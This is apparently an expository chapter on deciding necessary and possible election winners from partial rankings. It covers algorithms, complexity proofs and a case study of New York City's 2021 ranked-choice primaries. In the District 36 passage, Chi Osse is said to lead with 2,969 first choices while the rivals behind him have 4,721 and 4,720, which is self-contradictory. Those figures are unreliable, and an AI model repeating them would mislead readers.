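|---|---|---|
| a first, b second | 1 | 1 |
| a first or second, b third or fourth | 1 | 0 |
| a third, b fourth | 0 | 0 |

Whenever b gets a point, a gets one too, so the last two ballots cannot reduce a's lead of one over b. Candidate c can reach at most three points and d at most two, both below a's lowest possible total of five. So a is the necessary unique winner, and we don't need to ask the last two voters anything more.

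Xia and Conitzer's algorithm finds this because it places a and b together. On each of the two incomplete ballots, the block contains only a and b, and it can occupy places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. In these positions, a leads b by 0, 1 and 0 points respectively, so the algorithm counts each ballot as 0, the smallest lead. The separate calculation counts each ballot as −1 because it puts a in third place and b in second, although the voter prefers a to b.

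### The correction to the 2005 test

Konczak and Lang proposed the separate calculation as a test for positional scoring rules in 2005. They stated that a candidate is a necessary winner if and only if their lowest total is at least as high as every rival's highest total. The "if" half is correct, since a rival whose highest total is no higher than the leader's lowest can't get ahead in any completion. The "only if" half fails for the seven voters. In their proof, Konczak and Lang argued that if a rival isn't ahead in any completion, the rival's highest total can't exceed the leader's lowest. That would follow only if a single completion produced both totals.

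Xia and Conitzer call this "a subtle mistake." Konczak and Lang had claimed to solve both the necessary-winner and possible-winner problems in polynomial time. The claim is true for necessary winners, as the algorithm with the sliding block shows. However, Xia and Conitzer show that the possible-winner problem is NP-complete under some scoring rules, including Borda.

The 2005 test for necessary winners never stops a count too early, but it may lead to unnecessary questions for voters. Under plurality and veto it leads to none, because when a voter has put c above w, some completion of that ballot gives both c's lowest score and w's highest. Under Borda it can lead to many. If a voter has said only that they prefer c to w among ten candidates, the test calculates c's lowest score and w's highest separately, giving c one point and w eight. It therefore counts the ballot as a seven-point lead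 for w, although any completion puts c at least one point ahead.

For possible winners, the 2005 test can make the unsafe mistake of accepting a candidate who cannot win. It accepts any candidate whose highest total is at least as high as every other candidate's lowest. With the seven voters, b passes because b's highest total is 6 and the others' lowest totals are 5, 1 and 0, but a finishes ahead of b in every completion.

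The paper's Borda example also needs correcting. In it, p voters put x₁ first and x₄ last and leave x₂ and x₃ unordered, while q voters rank x₃ above x₂ above x₁ and say nothing about x₄. Konczak and Lang conclude that there are no necessary winners. But by their bounds, x₁ gets at least 3p points and its strongest rival, x₃, gets at most 2p + 3q, so x₁ is a necessary co-winner whenever p is at least 3q. With p = 4 and q = 1, x₁ gets at least 12 points and x₃ at most 11, so x₁ wins alone.

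### How long the test takes

Konczak and Lang give a running time of O(n·m²) for their bounds, for n voters and m candidates, so doubling the voters roughly doubles the work, while doubling the candidates roughly quadruples it. Xia and Conitzer prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time but do not work out the exponent. Once the sets are known, testing one candidate also takes at most about n·m² steps, because there are m − 1 rivals, n ballots and at most m positions for each block.

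Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners*, made the algorithm faster in practice. Their program computes the sets Up and Down once and reuses them for every pair of candidates. It also computes the highest total each candidate could reach and tests only those whose highest total is the largest. Nobody else can be a necessary winner, because if w's highest total exceeds c's, c loses in any completion where w reaches that total. For the seven voters, the highest totals are 7 for a, 6 for b, 3 for c and 2 for d, so only a needs testing.

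The program also tries the strongest opponents first, so that it quickly rules out candidates who aren't certain to win. For some common kinds of ballot, it can find the sets in time proportional to the number of candidates. These include ballots that sort the candidates into ranked groups without ordering them within a group, such as a ballot that lists only a voter's first few choices and places everyone else below.

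In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, these changes usually made the computation 10 to 20 times faster than a version that already reused the sets. With 10,000 voters and 100 candidates, finding all the necessary winners took 10 seconds or less under plurality, 2-approval and Borda, even for the most irregular partial rankings. The time grew in proportion to the number of voters. With 200 candidates, the irregular rankings took under 40 seconds, except for one Borda case that took 60. On real data from 5,456 people who rated up to 24 kinds of travel attraction, the program took 0.28 seconds.

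For these rules, computing time is no reason to skip the test before announcing a result. Recording exactly which comparisons each voter has made is likely to be harder.

### Majorities over each rival

Other rules use rankings to compare candidates in pairs. The simplest case is the Condorcet winner. Konczak and Lang's test for a necessary Condorcet winner remains correct. For each rival w, the test counts the voters who have put c above w and treats everyone else as preferring w. If c still has a majority against every rival, c is certain to be the Condorcet winner. Here, putting c as low as possible on every ballot gives a single completion that is the worst case against all rivals at once.

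There may be no Condorcet winner, so some rules also use the sizes of the majorities. Under *maximin*, each candidate's score is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the candidate's toughest opponent, and the highest score wins. Suppose 20 voters have ranked three candidates, nine as ABC, six as BCA and five as CAB.

| Candidate | Support against each opponent | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|
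| A | 14 against B, 9 against C | 9 |
| B | 6 against A, 15 against C | 6 |
| C | 11 against A, 5 against B | 5 |

If whole ballots are missing, the test is the same as for plurality, with maximin scores in place of votes. The worst ballot for A against B puts B first and A last, which adds one to B's support against every other candidate and nothing to A's. With two ballots outstanding, B can reach at most 8, so A is certain to win alone. With three, B can reach 9 and tie.

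Partly filled rankings are harder because a maximin score is a minimum, and the opponent who determines it can change from one completion to another, so we can't simply add up c's lead over w ballot by ballot. Xia and Conitzer handle this by also fixing an opponent x who limits c's score. For w to do at least as well as c, there has to be some x such that c's support against x is no greater than w's support against any opponent. The algorithm tries all (m − 1)² pairs of w and x, including those in which they are the same candidate.

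For a given pair, each ballot should put x above c and also put w as high as possible. These aims can conflict. If a voter has put c above w, then putting x above c also puts x above w, and w may lose a supporter against x. The algorithm still puts x above c wherever the voter's known comparisons allow it, then raises w as far as it can. This is never a mistake, because c loses one supporter against x, while w loses at most one against any opponent.

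With every ballot filled in this way, the algorithm computes w's support against each opponent. If the smallest of these numbers is at least as large as c's support against x, c is not certain to win alone. For c to fail as a co-winner, the smallest number has to be strictly larger than c's support against x.

### Bucklin: when ballots can't be treated separately

Under the *Bucklin rule*, a candidate's score is the smallest number k such that more than half the voters rank that candidate in their top k. The lowest score wins. A candidate whom a majority ranks first scores 1.

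When whole ballots are missing, we compare c's worst possible score with each rival's best. Suppose 17 of 21 ballots are in, and a majority is 11. A is first on eight of them and in the top two on 12. B is first on six and in the top two on nine. Even if the last four voters all put A last, A's score is 2. If they all put B first, B is first on ten ballots, one short of a majority, and in the top two on 13, so B's best score is also 2. A is therefore certain to at least tie with B. If B already had seven first places, the last four ballots could give B a score of 1, ahead of A.

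A rival w does at least as well as c if, for some k, a majority ranks w in its top k but no majority ranks c in its top k − 1. (For k = 1, a majority of first places for w is enough.) When rankings are partly filled in, Xia and Conitzer's algorithm tries each possible value of k. If a voter has not ranked c above w, the algorithm raises w and lowers c as before. If the voter has ranked c above w, the algorithm forms the same block and decides where to put it.

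The best position for the block may now depend on the other ballots. On some ballots, the block can go high enough to put c in the top k − 1 and w in the top k, or low enough that neither makes its cutoff. The high position helps w towards a majority, but it also helps c. Under a scoring rule, the algorithm could settle each ballot separately, but here it has to decide how many of these flexible ballots should place the block high.

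Suppose there are nine voters, so a majority is five, and let k = 2. Three ballots already have w in the top two, and one of them has c first. On four more, c and w are either first and second, or second and third behind another candidate. On the last two ballots, c is not first and w is not in the top two.

| Flexible ballots with c first and w second | First places for c | Top-two places for w | Result between c and w |
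|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | c ahead |
| Two | 3 | 5 | tie |
| All four | 5 | 7 | c ahead |

In the first row, c is second on all four flexible ballots, so c is in the top two on a majority of ballots and w is not. In the last row, c has a majority of first places. But if two of the flexible ballots are filled in as in the first row and two as in the last, both candidates have a score of 2. Someone who checked only the two extremes would therefore wrongly conclude that c is certain to finish ahead of w.

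Only the number of flexible ballots in each position matters, so the algorithm doesn't have to try every combination. Let W be the number of ballots that have w in the top k without using any flexible ones, let C be the number that must have c in the top k − 1, and let F be the number of flexible ballots. For k of at least 2, w can tie with c or beat it at this k exactly when W > C, C ≤ n/2 and W + F > n/2. In the example, W is 3, C is 1 and F is 4, so all three conditions hold.

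Bucklin is often used with a tie-break that compares how many voters rank each tied candidate in their top k, but Xia and Conitzer leave it out. An election that uses this tie-break needs an adapted test, because two candidates who tie at the same k no longer necessarily share the win.

### When one rival is not enough

Testing rivals one at a time works because a single rival is enough to stop c from winning. If several candidates will get seats, several rivals have to overtake c in the same completion to keep c out.

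Suppose the two candidates with the most votes each win a seat. A has ten votes, B and C have eight each, and three ballots are outstanding. A might not come first, because B could reach 11, but A is certain of a seat. A would finish third only if B and C both overtook A, and each would need three more votes to do that, or two if A loses ties. That would take at least four ballots, and only three are outstanding.

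When whole ballots are missing under plurality, finding the worst case is still simple arithmetic. With k seats, c is certain of one if the k closest rivals together need more votes to overtake c than there are ballots outstanding. Partly filled rankings make the problem much harder, because a vote may be able to go to one rival but not another. Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* that deciding whether a candidate is certain to be among the top k is coNP-complete even under plurality, if there is no fixed limit on the number of seats.

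The proof starts from an NP-complete puzzle. Given 3q items and a collection of sets with three items each, can we choose q of the sets so that every item is in exactly one of them? The proof turns this into an election with q seats, in which each item is a voter and each set is a candidate. Each voter's known comparisons allow only the sets containing that voter's item to be ranked first. Three additional voters are certain to vote for one additional candidate, who loses every tie.

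Each set has only three items, so it can get at most three votes. The additional candidate therefore misses a seat only if q sets get three votes each. That uses up all 3q votes, so each item's vote has gone to exactly one of these sets, and the sets solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives a way to cast the votes so that the additional candidate misses a seat.

Imber and Kimelfeld show that if the number of seats is fixed, say at three, the test again takes polynomial time under every positional scoring rule whose points grow no faster than a power of the number of candidates. Plurality, veto and Borda meet this condition.

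## Voting rules for which no fast test is known

When there are several seats to fill, it can be hard to tell whether a candidate is safe, even under plurality. Under some rules, it is hard even with a single seat. Four of these rules need a definition.

- Under *Copeland's rule*, a candidate gets one point for each rival whom they beat in a pairwise majority vote. The most points win.
- Under *ranked pairs*, we go through the pairs of candidates from the largest majority to the smallest. Each time, we fix the order that the majority prefers, unless it contradicts the orders already fixed. The candidate at the top of the finished ranking wins.
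- A *voting tree* is a knockout bracket in which a majority vote decides each match.
- Under *plurality with runoff*, the two candidates with the most first places meet in a second round, which a majority decides.

The table follows Xia and Conitzer and covers the case where voters have given scattered comparisons, every vote counts once and there is no limit on the number of candidates. P means that a polynomial-time test exists. A number in brackets is how many unknown comparisons per ballot are enough to make the problem hard.

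| Rule | Is c a necessary winner? | Is c a possible winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | P | P |
| Borda, k-approval with k of at least 2 | P | NP-complete (4) |
| Maximin | P | NP-complete (4) |
| Bucklin | P | NP-complete (16) |
| Copeland | coNP-complete (8) | NP-complete (8) |
| Ranked pairs | coNP-complete (8) | NP-complete (8) |
| Voting trees, including balanced ones | coNP-complete (16) | NP-complete (16) |
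| Plurality with runoff, c must win alone | P | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff, c may tie | coNP-complete (4) | P |
| Single transferable vote | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Only under plurality with runoff does it matter whether c has to win alone or may tie.

A ballot with eight unknown comparisons has at most 2^8 = 256 completions, which a computer can list quickly, so the difficulty comes from combining the ballots.

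### How one comparison affects several contests

In Xia and Conitzer's proof for Copeland's rule, candidates w and c start with equal points, and the question is whether w is certain of at least a tie. To get ahead, c has to overturn a third candidate d's narrow majority over c, which takes several more ballots that rank c above d.

On each uncertain ballot, the voter has put w above c, and d above three other candidates. If we put c above d, then w is also above d and the three candidates below it. Every ballot that helps c against d therefore gives w an extra vote against each of those three candidates.

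Whether those extra votes help w depends on the other ballots. Each of the three candidates leads w by three votes. The first time w moves above one of them, that lead shrinks to one vote, and nothing else changes. If w moves above the same candidate on a second ballot, w wins that contest and gains a point, enough to catch up with c. So c can get ahead only if there are enough ballots whose groups of three don't overlap.

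Moving a candidate up one place on a ballot always adds one point under Borda, but under Copeland it can add nothing or a whole point, depending on the other ballots.

Voting trees are hard for a similar reason. In that proof, c has to beat d in the first round, and each ballot that helps c do so also helps three dangerous candidates in their own first-round matches. A dangerous candidate can get this help once and still lose, but one who gets it twice advances and stops c in a later round.

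### From a puzzle to a runoff

Like the proof for several seats, the proof for plurality with runoff starts from the puzzle in which q sets of three items must cover 3q items without overlapping. Xia and Conitzer turn any such puzzle into an election in which candidate c is certain to at least tie exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

One example has six items, so q is 2, and uses the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}. The election has a candidate for each item, plus c and d. Each set gives one uncertain ballot. On it, the voter ranks d above the three candidates for that set's items, and ranks all four above everyone else except c. The voter has not said where c goes among these four, so four comparisons on the ballot are unknown.

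The other ballots are complete and produce the following starting position, in which c is below the other four on every uncertain ballot:

- c has four first places, d has four, and each item candidate has three.
- c beats d in a runoff, and would do so in every completion.
- Each item candidate beats c in a runoff by three votes.

(Such margins are easy to arrange. One ballot that ranks x, y and then the rest, and another that ranks the rest in reverse order followed by x and y, add two votes to x's lead over y and cancel out for every other pair. Putting a different extra candidate at the top of each of these ballots keeps them from affecting the count of first places among the others.)

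In this position, c meets d in the runoff and wins. For c to lose, d has to stay out of the runoff, so d needs fewer first places than the item candidates. Only c can take first place from d on the uncertain ballots. But when c moves above d, c also moves above the three item candidates on that ballot and gains two votes on each of them. The first time this happens to an item candidate, its lead over c falls from three votes to one. The second time, c leads by one.

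| c goes first on the ballots for | First places for c, d and each item | Possible runoffs | Can c still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no set | 4, 4, 3 | c against d | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5, 3, 3 | c against d or any item | yes, against d |
| {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} | 6, 2, 3 | c against any item | yes, against item 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6, 2, 3 | c against any item | no |

When candidates tie for the second spot in the runoff, Xia and Conitzer count c as a co-winner if some way of breaking the tie lets c win. So c must lose to every item candidate, and can move above each of them only once. In general, c must move above d on at least q ballots, passing three item candidates each time. Since there are 3q items and none can repeat, these ballots must form a solution to the puzzle.

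Checking whether c is certain to win alone is easier, because one rival who can win under one way of breaking ties is enough to refute the claim. Xia and Conitzer look for such a rival with a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard fast method for distributing things within limits.

How ties are handled matters in the hard version too. Under a fixed tie-break order, c would have to lose only to the item candidate who comes first in the order, and the construction would no longer work.

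### What the proofs rule out

An NP-complete or coNP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. Some researchers use a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, to argue that hard problems take exponential time. Under this hypothesis, it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true.

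An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time for n variables grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than exponential growth but faster than any polynomial.

Any lower bound for a voting problem that depends on the hypothesis has therefore lost its support. The entries in the table don't depend on it, so they still stand. The new algorithm also doesn't make any of these tests faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

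### Why possible winners are often harder

We can show that c is not certain to win by finding one rival and one completion in which that rival beats c, but showing that c can win requires a completion in which no rival beats c.

Testing a candidate against one rival at a time can give the wrong answer about whether the candidate can still win. For example, a, b and c might have three votes each in a plurality count, with one ballot outstanding from a voter who has ranked c last of the three. Candidate c will tie with a if the vote goes to b, and with b if it goes to a. But one of them will get the vote, so c cannot win or even tie for first place.

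Under plurality, we can still solve the problem quickly. We give c every first place the known comparisons allow, then check whether we can distribute the remaining first places so that no rival gets more votes than c. This is another maximum-flow problem, because each ballot gives one vote to one candidate.

Under Borda, one change on a ballot affects several totals. In Xia and Conitzer's proof, a rival w leads c by 4q − 1 points and can lose points only by dropping below other candidates on uncertain ballots. On each such ballot, w can drop below four candidates, three of whom stand for items in the puzzle. Each of those three then gains a point, and none can gain a second without catching up with c. For c to win alone, w has to lose 4q points, which again requires a solution to the puzzle.

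Candidate c is certain to win alone exactly when no rival can win or tie, so a fast test for possible co-winners also gives a fast test for necessary unique winners. The same shortcut doesn't work for checking whether c is certain to at least tie, because c can lose even when no rival can win alone. For example, if one voter ranks b, a, c and another ranks a, b, c, then under plurality a and b tie and c loses.

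Deciding whether a candidate is a possible winner takes polynomial time under plurality and veto, and is NP-complete under every other pure scoring rule. A scoring rule is *pure* if adding a candidate inserts one more value into the list of points without changing the others. Betzler and Dorn proved this classification in 2010 for all but one rule, which gives two points for first place, none for last and one for everything in between. Baumeister and Rothe proved that this rule is hard as well. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (Chakraborty and Kolaitis, 2020) reports that the classification is the same whether the candidate has to win alone or may tie.

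Chakraborty and Kolaitis also show that some simpler kinds of ballot make the problem easier. If every voter sorts the candidates into ranked groups without ordering them within a group, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under 2-approval and every other rule that gives only two different scores. But if each voter ranks only some of the candidates and the others could go anywhere, the problem is still NP-complete under every pure rule except plurality and veto. Their proof uses ballots that each leave at most two candidates unranked.

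### When whole ballots are missing

If the unknown ballots are completely blank, both questions become questions about manipulation by the outstanding voters, assuming they know all the other votes and can agree on how to vote. Candidate c is a necessary winner exactly when these voters cannot together stop c from winning, and a possible winner exactly when they can make c win. This holds even if the voters don't conspire, because if a plan to stop c exists, their honest votes could happen to match it.

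Researchers who study manipulation have hoped that computational difficulty would protect elections, because a group that can't work out how to cheat may not try. The same difficulty also makes it hard for officials to tell whether they can stop a count early.

Some of the difficulty disappears when only whole ballots are missing. Under Copeland's rule, the worst case for c against a rival w is that every outstanding voter puts w first and c last. Each of these ballots gives w a vote in all of its head-to-head contests and gives c none, and the order of the other candidates affects neither score. We can test each rival this way, so the necessary-winner problem is easy here, although the table lists it as coNP-complete for scattered comparisons.

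Deciding whether a candidate can still win may be hard even when few ballots are missing. Xia and Conitzer list results showing that it is NP-hard with one missing ballot under ranked pairs, and with two under maximin and most versions of Copeland's rule.

### Few candidates or few gaps

With a fixed number of candidates and equal votes, both questions take polynomial time under any rule that is quick to apply and treats all voters alike. Pini, Rossi and colleagues prove this in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (2010) by counting how many voters cast each ranking, since it makes no difference who cast it. With m candidates and n voters, there are m! possible rankings, each cast by between 0 and n voters, so there are at most (n + 1)^(m!) cases to check.

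With ten missing ballots, the saving is large, but the number of cases still grows quickly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Possible rankings | Ways to fill ten ballots one by one | Different tallies of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | about 60 million | 3,003 |
| 4 | 24 | about 6 × 10^13 | about 93 million |
| 5 | 120 | about 6 × 10^20 | about 2.5 × 10^14 |

So the method is practical for three candidates and perhaps four. With five, it still runs in polynomial time but is too slow for an official who needs a result the same night.

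Counting rankings no longer works if some votes have more weight than others. Lang, Pini and colleagues (2011) show why in *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes*, using an example with only three candidates. A plays B, and the winner plays C. All the incomplete ballots rank A above C, and A is certain to beat C, so C can win only if B beats A and then loses to C.

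No incomplete ballot can help with both results, because a voter who put C above B and B above A would have to put C above A, and these voters have put A above C. Given the fixed ballots, each result needs at least half of the outstanding weight. C can therefore win only if these voters can be split into two groups of equal total weight. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is NP-complete.

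Lang and colleagues then add a candidate D, who plays in the final and is certain to beat A and B but might lose to C. D is a necessary winner exactly when no equal split exists, so deciding whether a candidate is a necessary winner is coNP-complete with four candidates.

An algorithm can also be fast when some other quantity is small. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if its running time is a polynomial multiplied by a factor that depends only on one chosen quantity, the parameter. The total number of unknown comparisons is such a parameter. If the ballots have 20 in total, the election has at most 2^20 completions, about a million, and a computer can try them all under any rule that is quick to apply. Limiting the number of unknown comparisons on each ballot doesn't help in the same way, because the hard cases in the table have at most 16 per ballot.

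### Bounds from the majorities so far

Copeland's rule and voting trees depend only on who beats whom. For such rules, Lang and colleagues propose a quick test that ignores the individual ballots. If more than half of all voters have already put A above B, we record that A beats B. We let every other contest go either way.

In a voting tree where each candidate appears once, we can work upwards from the first round to find who can win each match. A candidate can win a match if they can reach it and at least one possible opponent has not already beaten them. If only one candidate can win the final, that candidate is a necessary winner. For m candidates, the calculation takes at most about m³ steps.

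Lang and colleagues give an example with eight candidates. In one half of the bracket, C plays D and E plays F. In the other, A plays B and I plays H. We know that A beats B, C, D, E and I, that E beats F, and that I beats H. The winner of the first half must therefore be C, D or E. A wins the second half and beats all three, so A is certain to win the final, even though A's results against F and H are unknown.

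The test never declares a winner too soon, but it can miss one, because it allows results that no set of ballots could produce. If the only voter has ranked A above B and has not yet ranked C, the test allows both B to beat C and C to beat A. So if A plays C first and the winner plays B, the test counts B as a possible winner. But B cannot win, because one voter cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

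If we add more candidates in B's position, the test lists all of them as possible winners even though only A and C can win, so the gap can be as wide as we like. The test is exact for a necessary Condorcet winner, and with three candidates it also finds every necessary winner of a voting tree in which each candidate appears once. In the other hard cases, it is worth trying first because a positive answer is conclusive and takes little computation.

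### Voters on a line

Sometimes we know where voters stand on the issues but not how they rank the candidates. In *spatial voting*, candidates and voters have positions on one or more issues, and each voter prefers closer candidates. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2023) assumes we know the candidates' exact positions but only a range for each voter's position on each issue.

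If candidates sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a single issue and a voter is somewhere between 1 and 3, the voter's ranking changes only at the midpoints between two candidates, which are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. That leaves four possible rankings instead of six. With ten candidates there are at most 45 midpoints and 46 rankings, compared with more than 3.6 million rankings when positions are ignored.

For each voter, a computer can list these rankings and find the one on which a rival gains most on c, then add up the results over all voters. This gives a polynomial-time test for necessary winners under every positional scoring rule, for any fixed number of issues.

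Possible winners also become easier to find when there is only one issue. In *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025) give a polynomial-time algorithm for every scoring rule that gives points to a fixed number of top places, such as the Eurovision Song Contest's 12, 10, 8 and so on down to 1. They treat the candidates as time slots, the voters as jobs and the points as machines in use. A voter's top choices are always next to each other on the line, so each job runs without a break. Limiting the number of machines keeps every rival from scoring more than c.

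With two or more issues, the problem is NP-complete even under 3-approval, but Shachnai and colleagues show that it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. When votes have unequal weights, the problem is again hard, even with one issue and four candidates under Borda.

These tests are reliable only if the positions accurately predict how voters rank the candidates. If a voter dislikes the nearest candidate for some other reason, the voter's real ranking may not be among those the computer listed, and an announced winner could lose.

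### Explaining a defeat

The counterpart of a necessary winner is a *necessary loser*, who loses in every completion. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, use necessary losers to explain why a candidate lost. Their explanation is a set of pairwise results that is enough to rule the candidate out, but would not be if any result were removed.

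In an election with five candidates under Copeland's rule, each candidate has four contests. One explanation of why d loses the election is that a won three contests and d lost two, so d can have at most two points. Another explanation needs only three of the contests d lost. Since d can then win at most one of the ten contests, the other four candidates share at least nine wins, and one of them must have at least three. Contet and colleagues prove that under Copeland's rule, a shortest explanation never needs more results than there are candidates.

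The unknowns here are whole contests, each of which can go either way regardless of the others. That makes the tests easier than with partly filled ballots, where moving one candidate can change several contests. Contet and colleagues trace the test for Borda to work by Schwartz in the 1960s. A candidate is certain to lose exactly when some group of rivals is sure to average more points than the candidate can reach. Copeland's rule is the special case in which every contest is worth one point. If c can reach at most two points, and two rivals already have two each but have yet to meet, one of them will get a third, so c has lost even though neither rival is certain to finish ahead of c.

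### Parties that have not named their candidate

In the cases so far, we knew the candidates but not all the votes. In *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026) instead assume that we know how every voter ranks every potential candidate, but not whom the parties will nominate. They mention the 2024 US presidential election, in which Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic nominee. A *necessary president* is a nominee who wins or ties for first no matter whom the other parties nominate.

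The results differ sharply from those in the table. Under Copeland's rule, the problem can now be solved in polynomial time, as it can under Borda and maximin. Under plurality it is coNP-complete, even if no party has more than two people to choose from. The same holds for k-approval and ranked pairs, and the result for ranked pairs holds even with only 12 voters.

The difference again depends on whether we can treat the unknowns separately. To test nominee p against a rival w under Copeland's rule, we choose from each other party the person against whom w does best compared with p. The choice for one party doesn't affect the contests with the others, so we can add up the results. Under plurality, w gets a voter's first place only if no party nominates anyone whom that voter prefers to w, which depends on all the parties at once.

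With few parties, even the hard cases are manageable. If five other parties have three possible nominees each, there are 3^5 = 243 line-ups, and a computer can work out the winner of each.

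## Ranked-choice elections with ballots still to come

Public elections with ranked ballots often use *instant-runoff voting*, the single transferable vote with one seat to fill. Americans usually call it ranked-choice voting. Each ballot first counts for its top choice. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass each of that candidate's ballots to the next choice still in the race. They repeat this until someone has a majority. A ballot is *exhausted*, and counts for nobody, once all the candidates listed on it are out.

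Officials can run these rounds on the ballots they have, but the result may be wrong even if the winner's lead looks safe. Suppose there are 100 voters and three ballots are late. On the other 97, A has 40 first choices, B has 29 and C has 28. C goes out, 24 of C's ballots move to B and four to A, and B leads A by 53 to 44. But if all three late ballots rank C first, B goes out instead. Then 20 of B's ballots move to A and nine to C, and A wins by 60 to 40.

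| Ballots counted | Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 in hand | First | 40 | 29 | 28 |
| 97 in hand | Second | 44 | 53 | out |
| All 100, late ones for C | First | 40 | 29 | 31 |
| All 100, late ones for C | Second | 60 | out | 40 |

B wins by nine votes on the ballots received so far, with only three outstanding. But if all three rank C first, B is eliminated instead of C, and A wins by 20 votes.

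B could lose because of late votes for C, who has no chance of winning. Checking only the case that looks worst for B, in which all three late ballots go to A, would have missed this, because B still wins by 53 to 47.

A lead in first choices doesn't guarantee a win either, even if it is larger than the number of ballots left. CBS News' *When will we know the official NYC mayoral primary election winner?* said of the 2025 primary that a candidate with such a lead over the nearest rival, and close to 50 per cent of the vote, would almost certainly win. That is a reasonable forecast, but it can fail. If three candidates have 48, 30 and 22 first choices and no ballots are left, the leader loses 52 to 48 if all 22 move to the runner-up.

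### Searching through elimination orders

Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that under the single transferable vote it is NP-complete to decide whether one remaining voter can make a given candidate win. As mentioned earlier, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that it is also NP-complete to decide whether that voter can stop a given candidate from winning.

Both proofs need an unlimited number of candidates. With few candidates, we can search through the possible orders in which candidates go out (*elimination orders*) instead of the possible ballots. Eight candidates have only 40,320 such orders, no matter how many ballots are missing.

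Jelvani and Marian (2022), in *Identifying Possible Winners in Ranked Choice Voting Elections with Outstanding Ballots*, give an algorithm that does this. It takes an elimination order and checks, round by round, whether the outstanding ballots could produce it:

1. Count the known ballots for the candidates still in the race, along with any outstanding ballots already given to them.
2. Find everyone who is level with or behind the candidate due to go out. Give each of them just enough outstanding ballots to be one vote ahead.
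3. If there aren't enough ballots for this, abandon the order.
4. Otherwise, eliminate the candidate who is due to go. Any outstanding ballots that counted for that candidate become free again, and the algorithm can give them to somebody else.

A reused ballot stands for a late voter who ranked the eliminated candidate first and the new one second. This works as long as the ballot has room for another name, and New York lets voters rank up to five candidates.

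In the example with three late ballots, eliminating A first would take 12 ballots to lift B from 29 votes to 41. The algorithm therefore drops both orders that start with A without looking at their later rounds. Eliminating B first takes two ballots, to lift C from 28 votes to 30. A then leads C by 60 votes to 39, and the one remaining ballot cannot close that gap, so A wins. Eliminating C first takes no ballots, and B then beats A by more than three votes. So only A and B are possible winners.

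### Why the smallest top-ups are enough

Once we fix an elimination order, we know who remains in each round, and so which candidate each known ballot counts for. We then only have to choose how to fill in the outstanding ballots.

A ballot given to a candidate stays with that candidate until they are eliminated. Giving a candidate more ballots than they need to survive a round leaves fewer for everyone else and raises the total that the others must beat when that candidate is due to be eliminated. So adding the fewest ballots needed in each round keeps the number needed in every later round as low as possible. If this still takes more ballots than are outstanding, no way of filling them in can produce the elimination order.

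The algorithm also holds ballots back until a later round, although real voters cast theirs before the first. This is harmless. A ballot that D first needs in round three can rank D first from the start, because D has to survive the first two rounds anyway. Ballots that are never needed can go to the winner of the order, whom they can't hurt.

The time to check one elimination order grows in proportion to the number of ballots and, at most, to the square of the number of candidates. The number of orders adds more to the total running time, and abandoning orders early reduces that time. If all the remaining orders have the same winner, that candidate is a necessary winner.

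### New York's primaries of June 2021

Jelvani and Marian tested the algorithm on the New York City primaries of June 2021. These had 63 contests, 11 of which had only two candidates and so needed no search. For the other 52, they treated the ballots cast in person as known and the absentee, affidavit and emergency ballots as outstanding. (An affidavit ballot is one that officials set aside until they have checked that the voter was entitled to cast it.)

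In 21 of the 52 contests, only one candidate could still win. In nine of these, that candidate already had a majority that the missing ballots couldn't undo. In the other 12, no candidate had a majority of first choices, so first choices alone could not have settled the result.

| Contest | Candidates | Known ballots | Outstanding ballots | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 13 | 822,410 | 165,689 | 3 |
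| Brooklyn borough president | 12 | 260,695 | 31,872 | 2 |
| Council District 9 | 13 | 23,193 | 2,624 | 3 |
| Council District 25 | 8 | 11,259 | 7,498 | 8 |
| Council District 36 | 5 | 21,486 | 1,883 | 2 |
| Council District 40 | 11 | 20,280 | 2,256 | 1 |

In District 40, Rita Joseph led with 5,060 first-choice votes, about a quarter of the total. Her two closest rivals had 4,073 and 3,849. Under plurality, the outstanding ballots could have put either of them ahead. Using the full rankings, the algorithm showed that nobody else could win, whatever the outstanding ballots contained.

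District 36 shows that a count of the ballots in hand can be misleading about who can still win. Chi Osse led by 2,969 first choices, followed by Henry Butler with 4,721 and Tahirah Moore with 4,720. A week after the election, officials ran the rounds on the in-person ballots, and Osse and Butler were the final two. But Butler could no longer win, while Moore still could, even though she didn't reach the final round. Since the two had almost the same number of first choices, the difference must come from the later choices on the known ballots. Moore's chance was slim, because she needed at least 1,726 of the 1,883 outstanding ballots.

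In the race for Brooklyn borough president, the candidate in third place could still win, although the one in second could not. In District 9, Bill Perkins led Kristin Richardson Jordan by 21.1 per cent to 19 per cent in first choices. The algorithm listed both as possible winners, and she won once officials had counted all the ballots.

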